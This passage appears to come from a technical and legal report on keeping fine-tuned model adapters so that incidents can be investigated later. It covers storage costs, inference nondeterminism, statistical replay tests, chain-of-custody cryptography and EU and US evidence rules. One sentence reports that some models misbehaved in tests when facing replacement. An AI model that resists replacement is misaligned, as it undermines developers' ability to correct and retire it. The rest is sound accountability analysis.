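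An adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested ranks from 1 to 512, and at rank 256 the Llama adapter would take 6.6 GB. In those experiments, adapters learned better when they covered all the matrices than when they covered only the attention ones (the first two rows above), so providers have a reason not to save space by adapting fewer. Outsiders can't calculate adapter sizes for GPT-4.1 or Gemini because OpenAI and Google have not published the models' dimensions.

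Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage at $0.000027397 per gibibyte-hour, or about $0.02 a month. Archive storage, meant for files that people rarely open, costs about $0.0012 a month. (A gibibyte is 7% larger than a gigabyte, so the bills below are slightly too high.)

| 100,000 saved models | Total size | Standard storage, per month | Archive storage, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
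| Adapters | 41 TB | $830 | $50 |
| Full copies | 14,100 TB | $282,000 | $17,000 |

One adapter therefore costs about ten cents a year in standard storage, and one full copy costs about $34. The figure of 100,000 is an assumption. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes providers that manage thousands of adapters.

Google charges for at least 365 days of archive storage even if the customer deletes the file sooner, so keeping a copy for six months would cost the same as keeping it for a year. It also charges $0.05 per gibibyte to read a file, or about $7 for a full copy, which is a small expense for something an investigator may open once.

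These bills leave out several expenses. Keeping copies in two regions, in case one data centre fails, roughly doubles the price, to $0.044 per GB in Google Cloud's example. A training file at Microsoft's 512 MB limit is larger than the adapter. Logs can be larger still, since a million conversations of 10 KB each take up 10 GB, 24 times as much as the adapter. Somebody also has to control access to the archive, answer investigators' requests and check from time to time that old copies still load. One engineer's salary would be many times $830 a month. Storage costs are therefore not a serious objection to keeping copies of adapters. Storing full copies is a real expense, though archive storage makes it much smaller.

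### What an adapter needs in order to run

Xu and colleagues tested how an adapter performs on a base model slightly different from the one it was trained for. They trained an adapter for Llama 3.1-8B, then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, one after another, and attached the old adapter to each updated version. Every combination scored worse on a general knowledge test than the original pair, but better than the model without an adapter.

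An investigator could miss a small difference in the base model, because the assistant would still work and show no error message. The regulator could then measure how often that assistant makes the false promise about late fees and get a figure that was never true of the lender's system. Larger differences cause visible failures. *Heirloom* describes an upgrade in which the new base model has fewer layers, different projections and a larger vocabulary, so the old adapter no longer fits.

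Tools such as *Cross-LoRA* (2025) and *Trans-LoRA* (Wang and Antognini, 2024) transfer adapters from one base model to another so that they stay useful to the customer. Wang and Antognini report that performance mostly improved after the transfer. That improvement helps a business but is a problem for a regulator, who needs the original adapter with its faults.

The provider would have to save several other things too:

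- The tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. If the numbering differs, the model receives different words from the ones the borrower typed.
- The scaling factor. LoRA usually multiplies BA by α/r before adding it to the base model. Thinking Machines Lab set α to 32, so at rank 16 the factor is 2, and anyone who loaded that adapter with a factor of 1 would be testing half the fine-tuning.
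- The number format, since providers often compress weights to fewer bits before running them.
- The system prompt, since the wrong one hid the fine-tuned preference in the wolf experiment.
- The serving software, including any instructions or filters that the provider adds without telling the customer.

A provider that promises to keep adapters must therefore also promise to keep their base models. This adds little to the storage cost, because all the adapters trained on a 70-billion-parameter model share one copy of it, which costs less than $3 a month to store. Running the model is harder. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) spread a Llama model of this size across four high-end GPUs, although an investigation would need them only during its tests.

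### Promises to keep base models

The clearest public promise is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a "low-cost first step", which fits the arithmetic above. Anthropic says it must still retire models from public use, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

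Anthropic made the promise because some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might have interests of their own. Incident investigation was not among its reasons. The promise does not mention customers' fine-tuned variants or give regulators a right to use the weights. But it shows that a large developer considers it practical to store base models indefinitely, and an adapter archive needs those base models.

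Other companies seem to have promised less than Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI has not said in its notices what happens to the weights of retired models, and if it discarded GPT-4.1, any archive of customers' GPT-4.1 adapters would be useless. The problem is smaller for open models such as Llama, because many people hold copies of them.

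### Why the same question gets different answers

Even if the provider has kept everything and the regulator types in the borrower's exact question, the answer may differ from the one in the screenshot. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the service normally draws one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the token with the highest score, so repeating a question should produce the same answer, but often it doesn't.

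In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and it groups its additions differently depending on the batch's size. This changes the results slightly, which occasionally changes which token scores highest and can then change the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to kernels (the small programs that do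 the arithmetic) that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This repeatability slowed models considerably at first. In the company's own speed test, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42 at best. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for repeatable output could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggested this as a reason companies used the technique mainly for debugging and verification. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had reduced the slowdown to between 4% and 17% of normal response time per token, on two open models. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong reason for a provider to refuse.

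The repeatable modes of serving programs work better for some models than others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes in two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang. With Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four set-ups matched on every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, all four set-ups produced mismatches in every kind of test. The paper's own program matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, for a fixed combination of weights, software and hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that outputs can diverge between types and numbers of GPUs even when the weights, prompt and software are the same. Its method gave identical results on three generations of GPU, but only for one kind of layer.

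Commercial services promise less than this. Microsoft lets customers set a seed for a model's answers and returns a fingerprint of the system that produced them, but warns that answers may vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

A provider also cannot add repeatability afterwards. Xin and colleagues express a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model, the deployment, the kernel settings and the state of the batch. If the service was not repeatable in March, an exact replay would need the state of the batch, which includes other customers' requests at that moment. Providers are unlikely to save the batch state for every answer.

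Hidden routing adds further uncertainty. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list it among the things a replay depends on, along with preprocessing, tools and silent updates. A provider might, for example, send some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. If the logs don't show which requests, the regulator could test the lender's model repeatedly without finding an error that a different model made.

Most investigations don't need an exact replay. In Xin and colleagues' test, changing only the server load altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%), so a rebuilt assistant should behave much like the original on average. The screenshot already shows what one borrower was told, and the regulator wants to know how often the assistant gave that answer.

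### Replay as a statistical test

Say the assistant makes the false promise in a fraction p of its answers to questions about missed payments. The chance that n independent runs all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the regulator needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln (1 − p)

This comes to nine runs for a rate of 30%, about 298 for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. An investigator who tries the borrower's question ten times and sees nothing wrong therefore can't rule out a problem that occurs at either of the lower rates.

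By the same formula, if the false promise never appears in 300 runs, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But if the lender's assistant held 20,000 conversations about missed payments, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 200 misinformed borrowers. To lower the limit to ten borrowers, or 0.05%, the regulator would need about 6,000 clean runs, which is practical. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, one GPU produced 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model in under a minute, even in the slowest mode. A larger model would need more hardware or more time.

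The formula assumes independent runs, but runs on a repeatable system may not be independent. At temperature zero, such a system gives the same answer to the same question all 300 times. The regulator should therefore use the lender's temperature setting and ask many different questions. Borrowers describe their troubles differently, and 300 runs of one wording put an upper bound on the error rate for that wording only.

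The rate at which the rebuilt assistant makes the false promise also can't establish what the original told a particular borrower who kept no screenshot. Her account is easy to believe if the rebuilt assistant makes the promise 30% of the time, but if it never does so in 6,000 runs, either she is mistaken or the rebuild is missing something.

### Retraining instead of saving

Keeping only the training file, settings and seed, and retraining the model if somebody complained, would save a provider almost no money. Xu and colleagues estimate that training one adapter on a moderately sized dataset takes about four hours on one A100 GPU. At an assumed $2 an hour, retraining would cost $8, which would pay for storing the Llama adapter for about 80 years.

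Retraining the model is also less reliable. OpenAI gives customers the same warning as Microsoft about rerunning a job with the same seed. Without the seed, the results can differ considerably. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. They then gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of the requests and another trained from the same model and dataset complied with 82%. Random sampling of the answers accounts for part of that gap, since repeated tests of a single model also varied.

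Fine-tuning made the models more compliant than the base in every combination, so a retrained copy would have shown that compliance increased, but not the compliance rate of the copy that ran. A retrained copy might also have a fault as specific as one false statement about penalties when the original did not, or lack it when the original had it.

For example, *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, didn't fix its training seed, so nobody can repeat the training exactly. But it released the adapters, which reproduce every result it reported.

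A provider can retrain a model exactly if it prepares in advance. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to check outsourced fine-tuning, recomputed training bit for bit. This required matching environments, repeatable kernels, the saved state of the random number generator and full checkpoints of the optimizer (the part of the training program that decides each update). Those checkpoints can be larger than the model. A common optimizer stores two extra four-byte numbers for every number it trains, which comes to 1.7 GB for the Llama adapter. A provider could do without the checkpoints if it reran the whole job from the beginning.

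The AI company Gensyn went further with *OPEN-1B* (2026), a model that lets outsiders replay every training step on different, ordinary hardware. To make this possible, Gensyn had to fix the order of the arithmetic, the data and the communication between machines before training began. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) is probably right that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem that takes resources to solve, rather than a fundamental limit. But few providers will redesign their training to avoid storing 0.41 GB.

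Retraining also needs the customer's training file. AWS does not keep that file after the job, and Wang and Antognini point out that some providers may not be allowed to host it. The lender's file contains borrowers' own words. Keeping it instead of the adapter would probably be worse for their privacy, even though a model can repeat some of its training data.

Retraining is more useful as an addition to a saved model than as a replacement for one. If the regulator trains five new copies with different seeds and all five make the false promise, the training file is very likely the cause. If only one does, the lender's result may have been due to chance in its training run. In either case, the saved adapter shows what the lender's own model did.

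### Three levels of saving

A provider can choose how much to keep. The costs below are based on standard storage and the Llama adapter. The last column is a high estimate because it includes three checkpoints, a training file of maximum size and a million logged conversations for each customer.

| | Manifest only | Adapter and manifest | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider keeps | Hashes, versions, settings, seed and dates | The adapter as well, with one shared copy of the base model and serving software | Earlier checkpoints, training file, prompts, retrieved documents and logs as well |
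| Size per model | A few kilobytes | 0.41 GB | About 12 GB |
| Monthly cost for 100,000 models | A few cents | $830 | $23,500 |
| What an investigator can do | Establish which version ran and when, and recognise a copy found elsewhere | Run the model, compare it with its base and measure error rates | Also look for the cause in particular documents or training examples, and count affected people directly |
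| What is still missing | Any test of behaviour | The customer's documents, tools and conversations | The state of the batch, and anything on the customer's own servers |

A manifest alone would help the lender's regulator only if somebody else still had a copy of the model. Keeping everything would let the regulator answer the most questions, but most of the extra data is borrowers' conversations, which are also the most sensitive. The middle level costs about ten cents per model per year and makes the comparison runs possible if the lender can supply its own documents and system prompt.

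The system prompt is the weak point of that plan, because the lender may have edited it several times since March without keeping the old versions. If the prompt passes through the provider's service, the provider could save each distinct version with the adapter. Each version would usually take up only a few kilobytes.

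## Proving that the saved copy is the model that ran

Suppose the provider did keep the lender's adapter, and in November it gives the regulator a 0.41 GB file. The regulator asks the rebuilt assistant 6,000 questions about missed payments and never sees the false promise. The borrowers' lawyers will want to know whether this is the adapter that ran in March. The provider could have removed the bad transcripts from the training file and trained a cleaner adapter in about four hours for $8, at the prices in the last section. The new adapter would load without errors and answer questions about overdue loans much as the old one did. An honest provider could also hand over the wrong file, for example by saving the final checkpoint when the lender had deployed the one before it.

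Courts deal with this worry through chain of custody, a record showing who held a piece of evidence and that nobody altered it. For a model, that record has to start when training ends, months before anyone knows the model will matter to an investigation.

### Custody from the end of training

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. When the lender's job finishes, the provider hashes the adapter, the earlier checkpoints, the base model and the training file. It then hashes those results together with the rest of the manifest:

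M = SHA-256(file hashes, settings, seed, finish time)

Anyone who has M can check that the manifest and every file it lists have not changed since that day. The later steps protect M and connect it to what borrowers saw.

| Step | Challenge it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the files when the job ends | Somebody edited the model later | Whether the provider hashed the right files |
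| Sign and timestamp the manifest | The provider wrote it in November | Whether its contents were true |
| Write the model's identifier into each inference log | Borrowers were talking to a different model | Whether the server had really loaded the model it named |
| Put the copy and manifest in write-once storage | Staff replaced or deleted them | What went into storage in the first place |
| Log every access | Somebody copied the model or tampered with it | Access that bypassed the log |
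| Test only on a duplicate | The tests damaged the evidence | Whether the rest of the rebuilt system matches |

Compressing the weights or merging the adapter into the base model produces a file with a different hash, even though the model behaves almost identically. The manifest should therefore include a hash of the version that the server loads, or describe the conversion exactly enough for an examiner to repeat it.

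A signature shows which company issued the manifest, but it doesn't prove when. The provider controls its own signing key and clock, so it could sign a new manifest in November and date it February. A timestamp authority prevents this. The provider sends it M, and the authority adds the time and signs both without seeing the model.

The access log needs similar outside help. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before:

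Lₙ = SHA-256(Lₙ₋₁, entry n)

*AI Identity* (2026) describes a system that records every fine-tuning and unlearning step this way, and calls undetected changes computationally infeasible. This is true only if someone outside the provider has a recent value of L. Otherwise, a provider that holds the entire chain can rewrite one entry and recompute the rest in seconds.

Switching on a seized laptop changes its files, but running a model doesn't change its weights, so testing on a duplicate matters less for a model. The main benefit of a duplicate is that both sides can test identical files while the original stays sealed.

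Most of these steps come from ordinary digital forensics. RFC 3227, a set of internet guidelines from 2002, advises investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first and to document who found, handled and stored each item. NIST SP 800-86, a 2006 guide from the US standards institute, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting, and recommends examining copies whose hashes match the original. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence, with enough documentation that another qualified person could check or repeat the work. Other standards cover analysis. None of these three documents requires a provider to keep anything.

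Dehghantanha and Homayoun credit these standards with addressing custody and short-lived evidence, but note that they don't describe weights, checkpoints, prompts or retrieved documents in any detail. The standards also suit evidence such as a disk image, which shows every examiner the same files, better than a model, which may give two examiners different answers. A provider could follow ISO/IEC 27037 perfectly when preserving the lender's adapter and still be unable to show that the adapter was live on the day of the screenshot.

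### Connecting an answer to a model

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody hashed it, but not that the file produced a particular answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability "model version attestation", meaning a dated link, verifiable by others, between an answer and everything that produced it, including the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving set-up.

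*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a case where such proof was missing. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States responded quickly. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

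Providers' own version labels are weak evidence of which model ran. Ristea and Mavroudis sent OpenAI's service the same prompt 69,600 times over two months, using six model names, a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Each response came with a system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind the answer. Each model name, including dated versions that customers treat as fixed, returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one never accounted for more than 18.8% of responses.

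Different hardware or serving software could also produce a new fingerprint, even if the weights stayed the same, and an investigator can't tell from the fingerprint alone which of these changed. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field, and its newer API doesn't include it. The lender's logs would be more useful if the server computed the model identifier from the weights it had loaded instead of copying the name in the customer's request.

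Signed responses are the easiest improvement. *AEX* (2026) proposes that a service attach a signed statement to each answer, tying it to the request. The design works with existing APIs and doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a provider could adopt something like it fairly soon. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating it is supposed to detect. The objection is fair when a provider is secretly running a cheaper model, but weaker for incident investigation. When the provider signs an answer, it doesn't yet know whether that answer will cause trouble, and the signature stops it from changing its account later.

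Trusted hardware requires less faith in the provider. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose memory even the computer's operating system cannot read. The processor hashes the code and data it loads there and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on which technology is used, on up-to-date reference values and on trust in the manufacturer. NVIDIA's chips can issue their own reports, and *EnclaveX* (2026) explains how an outsider can use one to confirm that a GPU is genuine and running in its protected mode.

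*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies the idea to a base model with an adapter, which is what the lender used. The system hashes both once at startup, then signs a statement that ties the hash, the input and the system prompt to each output. The working deployment in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) goes further. Its startup program checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration against fixed hashes, and the server can't load the model unless they match.

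Large services are probably some way from doing this reliably. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial production. However, this readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model, which an investigator may doubt. A companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), says that attestation on AI chips still requires research before regulators could rely on it, and that it best suits tasks on a single GPU. The 141 GB Llama model from the last section would normally need several GPUs. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the necessary key-management systems don't yet exist for AI services.

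A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust either the provider or the chip maker, because it shows mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a given model produced an answer. The technique is much further from commercial use, however. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU to prove a computation as a normal service takes to read the prompt. It also proves the output of a simplified, whole-number version of the model. The real model can diverge from that version on long texts, and when it does, an honest provider cannot produce a proof.

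Web browsers have relied on public timestamp logs for years to catch wrongly issued website certificates. A provider could publish M in such a log on the day the lender's job finished, and anyone could later confirm the date. M reveals almost nothing about the adapter, but somebody could guess the wording of a short system prompt and check whether the hashes match, so the provider should add a secret random number to the prompt before hashing it. The log proves that the manifest existed by that date, but not that the model ever answered a borrower.

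A tester can take a behavioural fingerprint of a model without the provider's cooperation. The tester asks the live model a set of questions, stores the answers and later checks whether another model responds in the same way. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. Two checkpoints from the same job are probably much harder to tell apart, and a provider that recognises the questions can train a substitute to give the same answers. The tester also has to collect the original answers while the model is running. The lender could have done this in March by asking its assistant 200 questions and storing the dated replies.

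### Using old conversations to identify the copy

A forensic copy also makes some checks possible that an ordinary customer can't do. *FlashProve-Next* notes that rerunning a request is an effective test when the checker has the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed. An investigator with a good archive may have all three. Even without the seed, conversations that the lender kept can help to show which of two models wrote them. If A is the saved adapter and B is another checkpoint, both running on the same base model, the investigator can calculate

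Λ = Σ log [p_A(token) / p_B(token)]

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that models A and B give to a token in the recorded answer, given everything before it and the lender's temperature setting. The sum covers every token in the answer, and a positive total favours A.

Suppose checkpoint A wrote the answers, and each token adds an average of 0.05 (an invented figure) to the log-likelihood ratio of A to B. A screenshot with 100 tokens would then give a total of about 5, making the answer about 150 times more probable under A than under B. Twenty such answers would leave little doubt. Distinguishing two very similar checkpoints would take more text. The test also needs the right system prompt and documents, and it can compare only the candidates that somebody thought to include.

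A dishonest provider that had the old conversations could train a substitute model to match them. The lender should therefore give the conversations to the examiner and withhold them from the provider until the provider has committed to a particular file.

### When the keeper of the evidence is a suspect

The comparison runs can shift blame from the lender to the provider, but the provider holds the saved copy, the base model and the server logs, owns the computers that run the tests, and probably employs the only people who remember how the service worked in March. Sidhu and colleagues note that regulations and standards usually make the companies that develop or deploy AI mainly responsible for monitoring, although outside auditors also contribute. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for providers to disclose evidence, so outside investigators depend on the providers'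 cooperation.

The lender has a conflict of interest too. It supplies the system prompt and documents for the test, and could leave out the file about an expired payment holiday. It should hash and timestamp each version of the prompt and documents when it makes a change, as the provider does with the model.

One remedy is an independent examiner who checks the hashes, chooses the test prompts and runs the tests. With an open base model such as Llama, the examiner can work on separate hardware, and the provider only has to hand over the adapter and the serving details. With a closed model such as GPT-4.1, the provider will probably insist that the weights stay on its own servers, so a suspect would control the machine being tested. Trusted hardware would help, and attesting one test server is much easier than attesting a whole commercial service. Examiners may also be hard to find. Dehghantanha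 and Homayoun say the field lacks trained investigators and mature tools.

Another remedy is to deposit M with somebody else, most simply the customer, who could receive it automatically when the job finishes. The lender would then notice if the provider later produced a different adapter that made the lender look worse. But the lender would have less reason to object to a substitute that cleared both companies, so a public log or a timestamp authority would protect borrowers better. A deposited hash can't restore a deleted file. A provider could also deposit several manifests for one job and later choose the most convenient, so each deposit should include the customer's job ID to expose duplicates.

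The borrowers' lawyers should also be able to test the copy themselves, since even an honest examiner may ask the wrong questions. Because a model's answers vary at random, a party could repeat a test until it got the result it wanted and report only that one. Both sides should therefore agree beforehand on the questions, settings and number of runs, and keep every answer. The model may also repeat details about borrowers from its training file, so testing should be supervised. Most borrowers could not pay for an expert, so the right to test the copy would probably matter mainly in group lawsuits.

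Early hash deposits seem the best value of these measures. They cost almost nothing, and the provider can arrange the examiner and the other side's tests after an incident. The deposits have to be made beforehand, because a hash deposited later can't prove that the saved copy existed before the incident.

### What courts require

A US federal court would treat the authenticity of the saved model separately from the reliability of any conclusions about it. To authenticate the model under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from one of the provider's engineers about the hashes would probably be enough.

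Rule 902 lets a party use a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling that person as a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the job record and the inference logs. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, where a hash or similar method identifies the copy. The provider's own employee can sign the certificate, but the party must give the other side notice and a chance to challenge it. A certificate for the adapter would show that the copy is exact, but the court would still need other evidence that this adapter generated the responses the borrowers received.

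Expert evidence must meet a higher standard. Under Rule 702, the party offering it must show that the expert's opinion is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it gives wrong results. The comparison runs should meet this standard fairly well, because the expert can report the number of runs and the margin of error. An expert who claimed to read the cause from the model's internal activations would find it harder to meet. In either case, the other side could challenge the rebuild itself, and a missing system prompt may weaken the evidence more than a missing certificate would.

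Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 test to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when, for example, a witness merely pressed a button and doesn't know how the system works. The proposed rule probably wouldn't cover the assistant's own answers to borrowers, because the regulator would offer them to prove what the assistant told people, not as expert opinion on late fees. But the rule could apply if the regulator had an AI agent investigate the model and submitted the agent's diagnosis without a human expert.

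The draft note to the rule would make good records more valuable, because courts would consider what the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent has access to the system. A party with a forensic copy could answer those questions much better than one with a few screenshots.

However, Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The judiciary published a draft for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance it for now, and revised it so that parties would ordinarily need an expert after all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary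 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing American evidence rules are mostly adequate. The one gap he identifies, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), is that no rule squarely prevents a non-expert from testifying about what a chatbot concluded. That gap shouldn't matter much to a regulator who brings a proper expert.

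The borrower's screenshot could be harder to authenticate than the saved model, because anyone can now fake a screenshot. Furman's committee has drafted a rule for AI fabrications, Rule 901(c), but is holding it in reserve. Under the draft, a lender that called the screenshot an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence of that. The borrower would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic, and a saved model that makes the same promise would help show this.

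The European Union has no general code of admissibility, so national courts apply their own rules. German civil judges, for example, weigh evidence freely, so they would probably hear evidence about the saved model and then decide how far to believe it. However, under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic signatures and similar services, courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and that the data has not changed since. A provider has to obtain the timestamp from a supervised trust service. A qualified timestamp would make it difficult to dispute when the provider created M, but it creates no presumption about which model answered the borrowers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU AI Act's logging and incident-reporting duties point towards model version attestation, although the Act does not define it.

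## Which laws already require records to be kept

Hashes, timestamps and examiners can't help if nobody kept the model. The lender deleted its assistant on 1 May, six months before the first complaint, so a law could have preserved it only by requiring someone to keep a working model before anyone knew of harm. None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States seems to require this. Some require companies to keep logs or documents about a model, and others apply only after an incident or once a lawsuit is likely.

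### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

Most of the record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The lender's assistant only answers questions about existing loans, so it is probably not high-risk. To test the Act on a system these duties cover, suppose the lender had also used its fine-tuned model to score loan applicants, which would make the system high-risk.

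The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the provider is the lender, not the company that sold it fine-tuning, so "system provider" is a clearer name for the role. The lender would also be a deployer, which is a company that uses an AI system in its work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Minimum period | Covers the weights? |
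|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | A system that can log events automatically | Lifetime of the system | No |
| 18 | System provider | Keeping technical and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | No |
| 19 | System provider | Keeping the automatic logs it controls | Six months | No |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keeping the automatic logs it controls | Six months | No |

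If the six-month minimum runs from the date of each conversation, the lender would have to keep a log from 30 April only until 30 October, two days before the first complaint. The period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, and a regulator could argue that six months is too short for loans that last for years. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the minimum. Lenders that count as financial institutions keep the logs with their other records under financial services law, which may set a longer period.

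The Act also gives few details about what the logs must contain. They must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The only detailed list in the European Commission's *Article 12* covers certain biometric systems, and even that list doesn't include a model version or hash. A lender could therefore comply with logs that show when its model ran but not which checkpoint it used.

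artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires the system provider to keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years, including the technical documentation. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation must cover how the provider built the system, which outside models it used and how it changed them, where the training data came from, and signed and dated test reports, among other things. A regulator could learn from these documents which base model the lender chose and whether anyone had tested the model on questions about missed payments, but could not use them to do the comparison runs.

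Even the documents may be incomplete for a model that the lender used for only two months. The Act requires system providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, but it doesn't clearly require them to keep earlier versions. A lender that replaced its model on 1 May might update the documentation to describe the new model and believe it had complied.

Authorities can also inspect a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and in some cases its source code, but these powers don't require a company to have kept the weights.

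None of the four duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force by late July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services such as credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the rules cover a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A credit-scoring model that went live on 1 March 2027 would not be covered at first. If the lender moved to a newer base model in 2028, that could count as a substantial modification and end the exemption, but the old model would probably be gone by then.

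### What Article 73 protects after an incident

Article 73 comes closer to protecting the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a system provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it informs the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the same restriction in its summary of the Commission's 2025 draft guidance.

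This would not have preserved the lender's model, because the restriction applies only after a report and the lender had nothing to report in May. It is also narrower than a duty to preserve the model, since its wording covers investigations that alter the system and the lender deleted its model as routine housekeeping. A lender that deleted the model after reporting an incident would very likely break its separate duty to cooperate, though Article 73 doesn't state this explicitly. The duty also falls on the lender, while the only copy of the weights may be with the company that sold it the fine-tuning service.

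The borrowers' losses may not count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal think tank LawAI, lists the four kinds of harm in the Act's definition: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude default fees and damaged credit records. The borrowers could argue that the false promises breached their fundamental rights, but this seems hard to argue about ordinary bad advice.

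Article 73 requires incident reports for high-risk systems, but it starts to apply before the main rules for those systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date for incident reports. The main high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest, and it is unclear how much Article 73 can achieve before then.

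When reports arrive, they may contain little about what caused an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun associate Article 73 reports with grey-box access, which is the kind the lender has. With that access, an investigator can reconstruct an incident only partially and identify only a probable cause.

### When a fine-tuning customer becomes a provider

The Act can also change who is responsible for a system. Under Article 25, a company becomes the system provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, as a lender does when it turns a general chatbot into a credit scorer. The chatbot's supplier must then give the lender information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

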